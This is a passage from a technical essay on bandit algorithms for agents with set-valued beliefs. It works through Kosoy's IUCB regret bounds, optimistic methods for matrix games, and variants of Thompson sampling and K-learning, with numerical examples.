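4. After each play, measure how far each hypothesis in the confidence set is from fitting the average outcome exactly. End the cycle when the largest of these distances, multiplied by √τ, reaches 2(D + 1)η. Here τ is the number of plays in the cycle, D is the dimension of the parameter space, and η is a constant that sets the width of the confidence set.
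5. Remove every hypothesis whose distance from fitting the average is more than η/√τ. Return to step 2.

Most versions of UCB choose an arm again in every round, but IUCB keeps the same arm until the results can rule out a substantial part of the confidence set. When a cycle ends, the worst-fitting hypothesis is at least 2(D + 1) times as far away as the cut-off in step 5, so the cut is always deep in at least one direction.

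In the example of the arm with the lamp, suppose θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Kosoy's way of counting gives this single unknown two dimensions, so the factor 2(D + 1) is 6. Suppose also that η is 1, that distance is the difference in θ, and that the lamp lights at exactly its expected rate. The agent starts with the hypothesis that θ is 1 and plays B. If the lamp lights 30 per cent of the time, the worst-fitting hypothesis is 0.7 away, and the cycle ends after 74 plays. The agent then keeps only values of θ between about 0.18 and 0.42. All of them make A the better arm, so the agent plays A from then on. A's outcomes give no information about θ, so that cycle never ends, but it causes no regret.

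If the lamp lights 60 per cent of the time, the first cycle lasts 100 plays and leaves the values from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent acts on 0.7 and plays B again. The worst-fitting hypothesis is now only 0.1 away from the lamp's actual rate, so the second cycle lasts 3,600 plays. Cycles get longer as the remaining hypotheses get harder to tell apart, but mistakes do less harm.

The regret bound follows from adding up the losses of each cycle. Because the reward is convex, the average reward in a cycle is at least the reward of the average outcome, so nature gains nothing by alternating between good and bad outcomes. Because the reward changes no faster than the outcome, the agent's average reward falls short of the maximin value by at most the distance between the average outcome and what the hypothesis allows. The stopping rule keeps this distance on the order of Dη/√τ, so the agent loses at most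 on the order of Dη/√τ per play, or Dη√τ over the whole cycle.

Each cycle also removes at least a fixed fraction of the confidence set's volume. After a number of cycles of order D², up to logarithmic factors, the set is so thin that the remaining differences hardly matter. The total loss is largest when all the cycles are equally long, and it is then of order D²η√T.

### The regret bound and its parameters

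With η tuned to the horizon, Kosoy's bound on the expected maximin regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ (R × D² × W^(5/6) / S) × √T + D² × C

C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on an arm's expected outcome. The journal article adds a bound that holds with any chosen probability and depends on T in the same way.

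The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, because IUCB only plays arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. The bound can therefore cover a traffic system with a continuous range of light settings, even if drivers react abruptly to tiny changes.

S, a generalised sine, measures the angle at which a hypothesis's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a straight line. If the line is a distance h from the centre, the sine is at least √(1 − h²). It is 1 for a line through the centre and 0 for a line that only touches the edge.

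When S is small, an outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. For example, if the line touches the disc at one point, that point is the only allowed outcome. But a point on the disc's edge 0.1 away from the allowed outcome is only about 0.005 from the line. The agent might lose 0.1 per play and need on the order of 40,000 plays to detect so small a violation.

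R measures how unevenly the parameters affect the equations. In a simple case with one equation per arm, R is at most the largest condition number of the maps from parameters to equations. A condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that a change of a given size can have. If R is large, a difference between hypotheses that greatly affects the reward may barely show in the outcomes.

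Both parameters are harmless in many natural problems. If each hypothesis fixes the probability of a single event, S is 1. If it fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, S is at least 1/k. For the doctor who adjusts a patient's doses, Kosoy finds that S is 1, R is at most 12, D is 10 and W is 5.

Even so, the bound is very loose for realistic horizons. A sharper version for finite outcome sets gives a factor of about 1,800 in front of √T in the doctor's problem, before constants and logarithms, so the bound is uninformative until around a million monthly visits. It does establish that the loss per round shrinks to zero at the usual rate, and the algorithm may do much better in practice. Appel and Kosoy later improved the dependence on the dimension. Kosoy's analysis does not consider how much computation each step takes.

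### Logarithmic regret

Ordinary UCB has logarithmic regret when there is a gap between the best arm and the rest. Kosoy proves a similar result in her thesis, but her gap is a distance between hypotheses. Suppose the agent acts on a wrong hypothesis whose maximin value is at least the true one's, and the arm it recommends is not optimal under the true hypothesis. The gap g is the smallest distance, over all such pairs of hypotheses, between the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm. If g is positive, nature cannot imitate the wrong hypothesis, and up to further logarithmic factors

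regret ≤ (R² × D⁴ × W^(5/3) / (S² × g)) × ln T + D² × C

For example, the gap is positive if, under every hypothesis, the best arm's worst case exceeds every inferior arm's best case by some fixed amount.

Logarithmic regret doesn't require a positive gap. H1 and H2 overlap, because B's expected reward can be 0.8 under either, so their gap is 0 by this definition. The test with an error rate of 1/T² still gives logarithmic regret, because nature can imitate H2 only by choosing rewards that average at least 0.7, which is above the benchmark of 0.5 under H1.

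### Why inequalities can be so hard to learn

The thesis also shows that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on D, S and R. Even for ordinary linear bandits, where S is 1 and R is 2, regret is at least of order D√T. Kosoy's upper bound has D² in place of D, so it may be possible to improve it.

For R, she constructs a problem with a single unknown angle. Each hypothesis has one good arm, and unless the agent plays an arm very close to the good one, the outcomes look almost the same under every hypothesis. The larger R is, the closer the agent has to get. If R is of order T^(3/2), regret grows in proportion to T, even though D is 2 and S is 1.

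Her lower bound for S also explains the trouble with inequalities. As S shrinks to 0 in her construction, the equations turn into inequalities like those in the following game. The agent chooses a direction x in a D-dimensional space. Nature sees x and then chooses a vector v of length at most 1. The reward is the inner product x · v, which ranges from −1, when v = −x, to 1, when v = x. Each hypothesis has a secret direction w, and its only constraint on v is that w · v is at least −0.5.

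If the agent plays w itself, its reward is at least −0.5. If it plays a direction more than 60 degrees from w, nature can answer with the exact opposite of x, for a reward of −1. That answer is the same for every such w, so the agent learns only that w is not within 60 degrees of x. In many dimensions, this rules out almost nothing:

| D | Share of all directions within 60 degrees of x | Regret grows at least like |
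|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | T^0.50 |
| 10 | 6% | T^0.78 |
| 50 | 0.009% | T^0.96 |

With 50 dimensions, the agent may need more than 10,000 attempts just to come within 60 degrees of w. The exponents in the last column are (D − 3)/(D − 1), from Kosoy's theorem, so no bound with a fixed exponent below 1 can hold in every dimension. Algorithms for adversarial linear bandits don't help either, because they require nature to choose v without seeing x.

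An equation such as w · v = −0.5 would be far more informative, because each new answer would give a linear equation for the unknown w. Without noise, about D independent answers would be enough to find w. Nature could repeat answers that reveal nothing new, but those answers fit all the remaining hypotheses, including the one the agent is acting on, so the agent receives at least the reward it was counting on.

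The same problem can arise when the agent sees only rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 arms and, under hypothesis i, arm i yields a reward of at least 0.7 while the others may yield anything. Nature can hold all the other arms at 0, so each failed trial rules out one hypothesis and gives no information about the rest. This matters little with two arms, but with thousands, a designer should look for a signal like the lamp, whose probability is fixed even though the reward isn't.

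### Optimism in matrix games

In a matrix game, the agent and an opponent each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the pair of actions determines the agent's expected payoff. Here the agent doesn't know the payoffs, but after each round it sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff, so it again has feedback beyond the reward. This is a special case of Kosoy's problem, with the agent's mixtures as the arms.

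O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted UCB to such games, and Kosoy calls their algorithm Game UCB. If the agent has k actions and the opponent has m, the algorithm computes an optimistic payoff for every pair of actions:

average payoff of the pair + √(2 ln(2T²mk) / number of times the pair has occurred)

For a pair that hasn't occurred yet, the agent sets the average to 0 and the count to 1. It then treats these optimistic values as the true payoffs and plays the mixture that guarantees the highest payoff whatever the opponent does.

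The opponent can prevent the agent from learning about some pairs by never choosing the actions involved. But the agent's expected shortfall in a round is at most the average margin of the pairs that the two players may actually choose, as long as the confidence bounds hold. So the opponent can hurt the agent only by playing actions whose payoffs the agent is then likely to learn. For payoffs between 0 and 1, adding up the margins gives

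regret against the value of the game ≤ 1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²))

In a game with two actions on each side, this is about 1,800 after 10,000 rounds and about 21,800 (0.02 per round) after a million.

On paper, Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, does better, since its bound doesn't depend on the number of actions the opponent has. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the two on random games with 10 actions for the agent and 5 for nature. In one test, nature drew its actions from a fixed distribution that changed every 50 rounds. In the other, it always gave the most damaging response to the agent's current mixture. They also tested ordinary UCB, which ignores nature's actions, and K-learning, a Bayesian algorithm with built-in optimism. (Thompson sampling, which is optimistic only on some of its random draws, can have linear regret in such games.)

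| Algorithm | Mean reward, changing nature | Negative rewards | Mean reward, worst-case nature | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 1.27 | 14.1% | −1.71 | 100% |
| Exp3 | 1.09 | 9.0% | 0.18 | 19.5% |
| Game UCB | 1.00 | 3.4% | 0.30 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.94 | 0.7% | 0.42 | 5.1% |

Game UCB scores about 0.27 less per round than ordinary UCB when nature is changeable but not hostile, and about 2.0 more when nature is hostile. On these figures, its average is higher if nature is hostile in more than about 12 per cent of runs. The figures come from runs of 1,000 rounds on one type of random game, so the threshold will be different in other settings.

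Game UCB also does not exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each, always playing rock earns 0.4 per round, and Exp3 learns to do this. Game UCB instead learns to play all three equally often, which earns 0, the value of the game, but is safe if the opponent suddenly changes strategy.

A simpler algorithm is enough if the agent needs only the best guarantee from a single action. Maximin-UCB, which Ito and colleagues analysed, also computes an upper confidence bound for every pair, but plays the single action with the highest worst-case bound. A pair whose payoff is Δ below the benchmark adds at most about 6 ln T / Δ to the regret, so total regret is logarithmic in T.

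Game UCB's regret can grow much faster than logarithmically, even in a tiny game. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* proves this for the earlier game with rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 for a match, in which the agent's best mixture plays the first option with probability 1/3. In the proof, the opponent plays close to its own best mixture for half the rounds. By then, the two players have matched on the second option about twice as often as each mismatch has occurred and four times as often as they have matched on the first. The margins therefore differ, and together they push the agent's probability of playing the first option below 1/3 by an amount of order √(ln T / T).

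The opponent then switches to the most damaging response. Game UCB corrects its mixture by only about T^(−3/2) per round, so recovery takes a number of rounds proportional to T. The total loss is of order √(T ln T).

The same paper gives algorithms with regret of order (ln T)². They first estimate the best mixture, then adjust it after every round in response to the opponent's last action, in steps of order 1/T. If the opponent keeps exploiting an error in the mixture, these steps are large enough to correct it in time. For agents that see only the payoff of the pair played, the paper proved this result only for games with two actions on each side. Zhang extended it to all finite games. His algorithm is still optimistic about rarely played pairs, assigning them the highest possible payoff, but uses plain averages for the others.

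The constant in front of (ln T)² depends on the game and may be very large, so these results don't replace the √T bound, which holds for all games at once. The results also require the agent to see the opponent's actions. As Zhang notes, an agent that sees only its own rewards can't do better than order √T, even if it knows that the game is one of a few in which each player has two actions.

### Confidence bounds over a set of priors

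In the fixed-mean reading, each hypothesis is precise, so the agent does not need to be pessimistic within hypotheses. A natural extension of UCB computes an upper bound for each arm under every prior in the set and plays the arm with the highest of these bounds.

Suppose the agent uses the Dirichlet priors with s = 2, and B has produced a reward in 3 of 10 plays. The most pessimistic prior gives B an expected reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With a margin of two standard deviations, B's upper bound is 0.49, just below A's 0.5. The most optimistic prior gives 0.42 and 0.14, so B's upper bound is 0.69 and the agent tries B again.

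The margin is essential. Suppose B's mean is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the weight on 0.7 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Without the margin, an agent would judge B by its highest expected reward, which starts at 0.62, and would leave B for good as soon as failures outnumbered successes by two. If B's mean is 0.7, this happens with probability (3/7)², or 18 per cent, so the regret would still grow in proportion to T.

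Researchers have mostly developed such rules for Bayesian optimisation, where the arms are points in a continuous space and nearby points have similar rewards. The usual prior is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. *Bayesian Multi-Scale Optimistic Optimization* (2014) gives the standard upper bound for a single prior:

upper bound at a point = posterior mean + √β × posterior standard deviation

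Here β sets the width of the margin. Rodemann and Augustin proposed a rule for imprecise Gaussian processes, which are sets of Gaussian process priors. The rule raises a point's score if the priors give it different means. This is closely related to taking the highest upper bound. If the priors differ only in their means, they all give the same posterior standard deviation, so the highest bound is the midpoint of the posterior means, plus half their range, plus the usual margin.

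If at least one prior in the set gives a valid upper bound, the highest bound is also valid, because it is at least as large. Using the highest bound leads to extra exploration, and the amount depends on how quickly the estimates from different priors converge. In the Dirichlet model with s = 2, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates after n plays is 2/(n + 2). Over 10,000 plays of an arm, these gaps add up to about 18, so the usual argument for UCB still gives a useful regret bound. If the set contains priors whose estimates no data can change, the gap never shrinks and the argument fails. For imprecise Gaussian processes, a regret bound would require proof not only that the upper bound is valid, but also that the estimates converge fast enough at the points the agent visits.

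Taking the highest bound also offers no protection if every prior in the set is wrong. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) shows this with a single prior in a search for a function's minimum. When the prior was badly chosen, the standard rule's confidence bands were inaccurate. The rule kept testing points around 10 and missed the minimum near −3. A rule that used confidence sequences, which are confidence sets that stay valid throughout the search, found the minimum. When the prior was right, both rules found it, but the standard one was faster.

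When there are only a few arms, a designer can avoid the problem by ignoring the priors and using UCB1, whose guarantee doesn't depend on them. A set of priors is more useful when there are too many arms to try each one, but the designer must then be confident that at least one of the priors is adequate.

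## Thompson sampling when there is no single posterior

An upper confidence bound needs only the highest estimate that a set of priors allows. Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution to draw from, and an agent with set-valued beliefs doesn't have one. A designer can fill the gap in several ways:

- Choose one prior from the set and sample from its posterior.
- In each round, draw a prior at random, then draw a hypothesis from that prior's posterior.
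- Draw one hypothesis from the posterior of every corner of the set, and combine the draws with a decision rule.
- Give each set-valued hypothesis a weight, draw one, and play the arm with the highest lower expectation under it.

Weighting set-valued hypotheses suits the floor reading. The other methods suit the fixed-mean reading, where every hypothesis is precise and only the prior is ambiguous.

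### Sampling from a set of priors

Suppose B's mean is 0.3 or 0.7, and the weight on 0.7 may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent that picks the middle prior, with a weight of 0.5, is an ordinary Thompson sampler from then on, and the other priors in the set don't affect its choices.

An agent that draws a prior in each round needs probabilities for the priors, even though this method seems more faithful to the set. If it tosses a fair coin between the two corners, it plays B in the first round with probability 0.5, just like the agent with the middle prior. After that, it learns more slowly than the other agent and gains no protection in return. For example, after seven successes and three failures of B, the posterior probability that B's success rate is 0.7 is 0.88 under one corner and 0.99 under the other, so the coin-tossing agent plays B with probability 0.94. The agent with the middle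 prior plays it with probability 0.97, because Bayes' rule has also shifted belief towards the corner that predicted the data better.

If the agent draws from both corners independently, the result depends on how it combines the draws. In the first round, an agent that plays B when at least one draw is 0.7 does so with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84, while one that requires both draws to be 0.7 does so with probability 0.16. Requiring both draws to be 0.7 is a randomised version of maximin and has the same weakness. If one corner assigns zero probability to 0.7, the agent never tries B.

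### What a low prior weight costs

The choice of prior matters because Thompson sampling tries an arm only as often as the posterior favours it. For the running example, the approximate regret over 10,000 rounds is:

| Prior weight on 0.7 | Regret if B's mean is 0.7 | Regret if B's mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 240 | 2.4 |

The two regrets in each row are linked. Given the history, the true mean and the drawn mean have the same distribution under the agent's prior. So the agent is exactly as likely to face 0.7 and draw 0.3 as it is to face 0.3 and draw 0.7. Both mistakes cost 0.2, which gives, for a prior weight w on 0.7,

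regret if B's mean is 0.7 = (1 − w) / w × regret if B's mean is 0.3

A small w therefore reduces regret slightly when B is bad and increases it a lot when B is good. For a set of priors from 0.2 to 0.8, the middle prior minimizes the larger of the two regrets, at about 5.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, found the general pattern for two arms and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has prior weight p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They proved matching lower bounds with bandits like the running example, except that the gap between the arms shrinks as the horizon grows. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.035 and the regret is at least 4.2. With p = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.6. Both bounds are small, but reducing the prior weight of the truth from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the bound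 by seven.

Their proofs use the fact that, under Bayes' rule, 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis has the same expected value however much data the agent collects. If B's true mean is 0.7 and the prior gives that value a probability of 0.2, the number starts at 5 and its average over many runs stays at 5. In most runs it soon falls to nearly 1 because the agent learns the truth, so in a few runs it must be enormous. In those runs B fails several times early on, and the agent may then ignore it for thousands of rounds. These rare runs account for much of the regret.

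Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little. EXP4, an adversarial bandit algorithm that can also start from prior weights, has the same worst-case dependence on those weights as Thompson sampling has on its prior, up to logarithmic factors.

### The worst prior in the set

A designer who runs Thompson sampling with one prior may want a guarantee that covers every other prior in the set. If a bandit really comes from a prior P while the agent uses a prior Q, then no hypothesis is more than a certain number of times as likely under P as under Q. That number limits how much the average regret can grow. Together with the bound that Bubeck and Liu proved for a correct prior, this gives

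regret averaged over P ≤ (largest ratio of P to Q over all hypotheses) × 14√(KT)

Suppose P can give 0.7 any weight from 0.2 to 0.8. If Q gives it a weight of 0.5, the largest ratio of P's weight to Q's is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If Q is at the edge of the set and gives it a weight of 0.2, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A designer should therefore choose a prior from the interior of the set. With N hypotheses and a set that contains every prior, the uniform prior gives a ratio of N. If the mean is continuous and the set includes priors concentrated arbitrarily tightly around single values, the ratio is infinite and the argument gives no guarantee.

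With a few unrelated arms, the designer can often avoid the problem by using an uninformative prior, such as a uniform one. Liu and Li point to earlier proofs that Thompson sampling with such a prior has regret comparable to UCB on every ordinary bandit, not just on average. For rewards of 0 or 1, the uniform prior is in the Dirichlet set with s = 2, where its share t is one half.

Another way to compare priors is by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

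2 × T² × distance between the priors × largest possible difference between two arms' means

The square of T comes from two sources. In each round, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with probability at most about twice the distance, so over T rounds the chance of any change is at most 2T times the distance. A single changed choice can then alter the agent's choices in all the remaining rounds.

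This bound is useless for long horizons. The distance between the weights 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.3, and the largest difference between A and B is 0.2, so the bound is 0.12 × T². From the second round on, that is more than the agent could lose by always playing the worse arm. The bound is meant for short tasks with nearly correct priors. With a distance of 0.01 and ten rounds, the bound is 0.4, while the most the agent could lose is 2. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the dependence on T² is unavoidable for some priors with very many arms.

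Their result covers agents that take several draws from the posterior and combine them by any rule, but the bound on sensitivity to errors in the prior grows in proportion to the number of draws. For example, an agent that draws k times and plays the arm with the highest drawn mean explores more than an agent that draws once, but can be k times as sensitive to those errors.

If the agent faces many similar tasks, it can shrink the set of priors by learning from them. A news site that recommends articles to new visitors has only a few rounds with each one, but it can estimate from earlier visitors how tastes vary. For two standard types of prior, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed grows like the inverse square of the desired distance between the estimated and true priors. They simulated tasks of ten rounds with six arms whose means were correlated. After 5,000 exploratory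 tasks, an agent that had estimated both the averages and the correlations was competitive with one that had the correct prior. The performance of an agent that had estimated only the averages levelled off much lower.

### Favouring hypotheses that promise more

Thompson sampling can also fail with a prior that looks neutral. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two arms and N hypotheses. Arm 1 has a mean of 0.5 under every hypothesis. Arm 2 has a mean of 1 under the true hypothesis and at most 0.4 under the others. The prior is uniform, so the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/N.

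The agent plays arm 2 only if it draws the true hypothesis, and it learns nothing from arm 1. With 10,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, it spends about 6,300 rounds on average before it first tries arm 2, losing 0.5 per round.

Feel-Good Thompson sampling adds a reward for optimism. After every round, the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by

exp(λ × the highest mean that the hypothesis gives any arm)

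with an upper limit on that mean, and then draws as usual. The weight of the true hypothesis now grows relative to the others by a factor of exp(0.5λ) per round even while the agent plays arm 1. With λ = 1/√T = 0.01, the average wait for the first trial of arm 2 falls from about 6,300 rounds to about 700.

If B's mean is 0.3, this optimism makes the agent keep playing an inferior arm. The best available mean is 0.2 higher under the hypothesis that B's mean is 0.7 than it is in truth, so the odds of that hypothesis grow by 0.2 per cent per round, and the agent has to play B from time to time to bring them back down. In the long run it plays B in about 0.6 per cent of rounds, which reduces its total reward by about 12 over 10,000 rounds. Zhang suggests starting with a large λ and decreasing it.

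With N hypotheses, the regret of the modified method is at most of order √(KT ln N), whichever hypothesis is true. A designer with a set of priors can therefore start from the uniform prior, because the low weight it gives the true hypothesis affects the bound only through ln N. The guarantee also covers bandits where an adversary chooses some information that the agent sees before each round, such as the type of customer, provided the mean reward is fixed given that information and the arm. It therefore applies under the fixed-mean reading but not when nature can change the rewards.

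### Drawing a set-valued hypothesis

In the floor reading, suppose the agent starts with equal weights on H1 (B pays at least 0.3 on average) and H2 (B pays at least 0.7). It updates the weights with the highest likelihood that each hypothesis allows. Each round, it draws one of the two hypotheses and plays A if it drew H1 or B if it drew H2.

Because H1 contains H2, this update never raises H2 above its starting share, so the agent plays A with a probability of at least 0.5 in every round. If H2 is true and B yields 0.7, the agent's expected loss is at least 0.1 in every round, or at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

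This calculation is favorable to the agent because it allows H2 to keep its share after a mixture of successes and failures. If the likelihoods let B's chance of success change in every round, successes no longer make up for failures. The agent then plays B only about 30 times in 10,000 rounds and loses nearly 2,000, almost as much as if it had never tried B. Raising H2's starting weight to 0.99 doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent still loses at least 0.002 per round even with the more favorable likelihoods.

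Taking several draws helps. Suppose the agent draws 14 times and acts on the drawn hypothesis with the highest maximin value. As long as B's average stays at or above 0.7, the generous likelihoods keep the share of H2 at one half. The chance of drawing H1 every time is then 1 in 16,384, so the agent expects to play A less than once in 10,000 rounds. If B yields a steady 0.3, the share of H2 falls to nearly zero after a few dozen plays, and the agent loses about 7. An unlucky run can push B's average below 0.7 even if H2 is true, so a careful designer would use more draws. With enough draws, the agent always acts on the most promising hypothesis that still has a noticeable share, much as UCB would.

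Plain Thompson sampling does work when the set-valued hypotheses differ in something that nature can't influence. In the variant of B with a lamp, the lamp lights with a fixed probability θ, and B always pays when it does. The agent can start with an ordinary prior over θ, update it only on whether the lamp lights, and play B whenever the θ it draws is above 0.5. This amounts to playing an ordinary bandit in which B pays only when the lamp lights. The actual reward is never lower than the reward in that bandit, so the bound from Bubeck and Liu also limits the agent's maximin regret, averaged over the prior, whatever nature does when the lamp stays off.

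### Sampling the best arm directly

Best-case likelihoods are not always a bad idea. Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, uses them in a version of Thompson sampling that needs a prior only over which arm is best:

1. Give each arm a prior probability of being the best.
2. For each arm, find the highest likelihood of the data under any combination of means that makes this arm the best. Statisticians call this the profile likelihood.
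3. Multiply the prior probability by the profile likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw an arm from this generalised posterior and play it.

Suppose B has succeeded in 3 of 10 plays, A's mean is known to be 0.5, and each arm starts with a probability of one half of being the best. If A is best, the data are most likely when B's mean is 0.3, which gives them a probability of 0.0022. If B is best, its mean is at least 0.5, and the data are most likely when it is exactly 0.5, which gives them a probability of 0.0010. The agent therefore plays B next with probability 0.31. After 30 successes in 100 plays, that probability would be about 0.0003.

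The method works here because "A is best" and "B is best" exclude each other except when the arms tie, so evidence can favor one over the other. In the floor reading, making the hypotheses exclusive doesn't help. The agent could compare "B's floor is at least 0.7" with "B's floor is below 0.7", but a nature with a lower floor may still give high rewards in every round, so good results would fit both hypotheses equally well.

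This approach appeals to someone with a set of priors because it removes much of the ambiguity. The designer no longer needs a distribution over the possible means, only a probability for each arm. Hard constraints are also easy to include. For example, if the designer knows that the means rise and then fall along a row of arms, the agent can search for the highest likelihood only among such patterns.

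Wang proved that, with a uniform prior and a Gaussian likelihood, the expected regret is at most of order √(KT ln K), and logarithmic in T if the gaps are fixed. The rewards don't have to be Gaussian. In the rising-and-falling case, only the best arm's two neighbours contribute to the leading term of the regret. All of these results assume that each arm's reward distribution stays the same, so they don't cover adversarial rewards.

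### A game that Thompson sampling never learns

In a matrix game, the opponent can decide which payoffs the agent gets to see. O'Donoghue and colleagues used this to build a small game in which Thompson sampling fails completely. The agent and the opponent choose at the same time, and the opponent pays the agent the following amounts:

| | Agent plays 1 | Agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays 1 | r | 0 |
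| Opponent plays 2 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knows everything except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each value of r is a set-valued hypothesis, since it leaves the opponent's choice open.

If r is 1, the agent should always play action 1, which guarantees it at least 0. If r is −1, its best strategy is to choose between the two actions with a fair coin, which guarantees an average of −0.5. A Thompson sampler draws a value of r in each round and plays the best strategy for that value.

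Suppose r is actually 1, and the opponent knows this and always plays 2. With probability one half, the agent draws r = −1 and tosses its coin, and half of those tosses lead it to play 2. So in a quarter of all rounds, it loses 1 instead of getting 0. It never learns that r is 1, because r affects the payoff only when both players choose 1. Its regret stays at 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

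In an ordinary bandit, an overly pessimistic draw does no lasting harm, because a later draw will be optimistic and the agent will then try the neglected arm and learn from it. Here, the agent learns nothing from playing either 1 or 2. When it is optimistic about r, it plays 1, which is correct, but when it is pessimistic, it plays 2 half the time, which loses it a reward. It avoids this loss only if it is optimistic in every round.

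O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors with unknown payoffs and noisy observations. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling did well against a copy of itself but much worse against an opponent who knew the payoffs and always played the most damaging response to the sampler's current mixture. In their random games, Thompson sampling averaged only 0.03 per round against the most damaging response, about a tenth of Game UCB's average. A Thompson sampler that ignored nature's actions averaged −1.70.

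### Opponents who know no more than the agent

Some other results seem to contradict this failure. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, studied Markov games, in which the players' actions also determine what situation, or state, they face next. At the start of each episode, their agent draws a complete game from its posterior and computes the best guaranteed strategy for it. They proved that the agent's regret against the value of the true game is at most

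37 × H × S × √(A × B × K × H × ln(S × A × B × K × H))

Here, K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions available to the two players. The bound holds whatever learning algorithm the opponent uses.

The opponent's algorithm, however, uses only the history both players share, and the regret is an average over the prior. In the small game above, such an opponent can't know whether r is 1. If it always plays 2, it gains 0.25 per round when r is 1. But when r is −1, the agent's average payoff is −0.25, which is 0.25 better than the value of that game, so the agent's regret averaged over the two cases is zero.

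The proof fails for an informed opponent because the opponent's choices are evidence about the game. If an opponent always plays 2 when r is 1 and mixes its actions when r is −1, a long run of 2s strongly suggests that r is 1. The agent's posterior is not updated on this evidence, so the drawn game and the true game no longer have the same distribution given the history. The agent could use the evidence only if it had a model of how the opponent chooses, and a credal set leaves that unspecified.

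Yueh and colleagues tested an agent against three opponents in a chase on a three-by-three grid. The agent tried to keep its distance, and neither player initially knew how reliably its moves would work. The agent's regret was highest against an opponent who knew the true game, stayed close to zero against another posterior sampler, and was lowest against an opponent that responded to how often the agent had played each action. The bound is loose. For a game with one state, one step and two actions per player, it exceeds the largest possible loss at 10,000 episodes, and after a million episodes it is still about 0.29 per episode.

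Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, had already proved a similar result for games that never restart. Their agent knows the rewards but not how the state changes. It draws a new game from its posterior, starting a new phase, when its visits to some combination of state and actions have doubled or when the current phase is longer than the previous one. Regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent who reacts to the shared history. The guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time, whatever fixed strategy the opponent uses. Otherwise, the opponent could trap an inexperienced agent in a bad state forever. Again, the result averages over the prior and does not cover an opponent who knows the true game.

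A guarantee that holds for each game separately is harder to obtain. According to *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), no earlier posterior sampling method for Markov games had one. Its own method is for self-play, in which the designer controls both players, so it can solve a game in training but does not defend against a hostile opponent.

*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (Cohen, He and Wang, 2026) moves further from the adversarial setting. In its continuous-time game, any number of players each control their own state, such as a position, and their costs depend on everyone's states. The same unknown matrix governs how every player's state drifts. If everyone uses Thompson sampling, each player's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √(T ln T), regardless of the number of players, and no player can lower its long-run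 average cost by switching strategies alone. Each player learns the matrix from the movements of its own state, so the others can't hide it. But the result assumes that the other players follow the algorithm, so it doesn't cover players who want to do harm.

### K-learning

K-learning replaces the random draw with a calculation that is always optimistic. For an uncertain payoff, the agent computes

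optimistic value = τ × ln(posterior average of exp(payoff / τ))

The temperature τ controls the degree of optimism. If the payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean is 0, but its optimistic value at τ = 1 is 0.43. The optimistic value is never below the mean, and it approaches the mean as the agent learns the payoff.

In a matrix game, the agent computes an optimistic value for each of its actions against every possible mixture of the opponent. It then looks for the mixture and the temperature that minimise

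τ × ln(sum over the agent's actions of exp(optimistic value / τ))

and plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(optimistic value / τ). This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

In the game with the unknown r, the minimum is at a temperature of 0 with an opponent who always plays 2. The agent therefore always plays 1. It never finds out what r is, but if r is 1, it has no regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that with payoffs between 0 and 1, k actions for the agent and m for the opponent, the regret averaged over the prior is at most

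2√(mkT × ln k × (1 + ln T))

With two actions each, this is about 1,060 after 10,000 rounds.

They present the bound as valid against any opponent, including one that knows the payoffs. But one step of the proof treats the opponent's mixture as a function of the shared history, which it isn't if the opponent knows the payoffs. In the same small game, suppose the agent gives r = 1 a probability of 1 per cent. K-learning then plays 2 in about 28 per cent of rounds. If r is 1, an informed opponent can keep playing 2, so the agent never sees r and loses about 0.28 per round for ever. Thompson sampling with the same prior would lose about 0.50 per round. Averaged over the prior, K-learning loses about 0.003 per round, but the total grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the bound.

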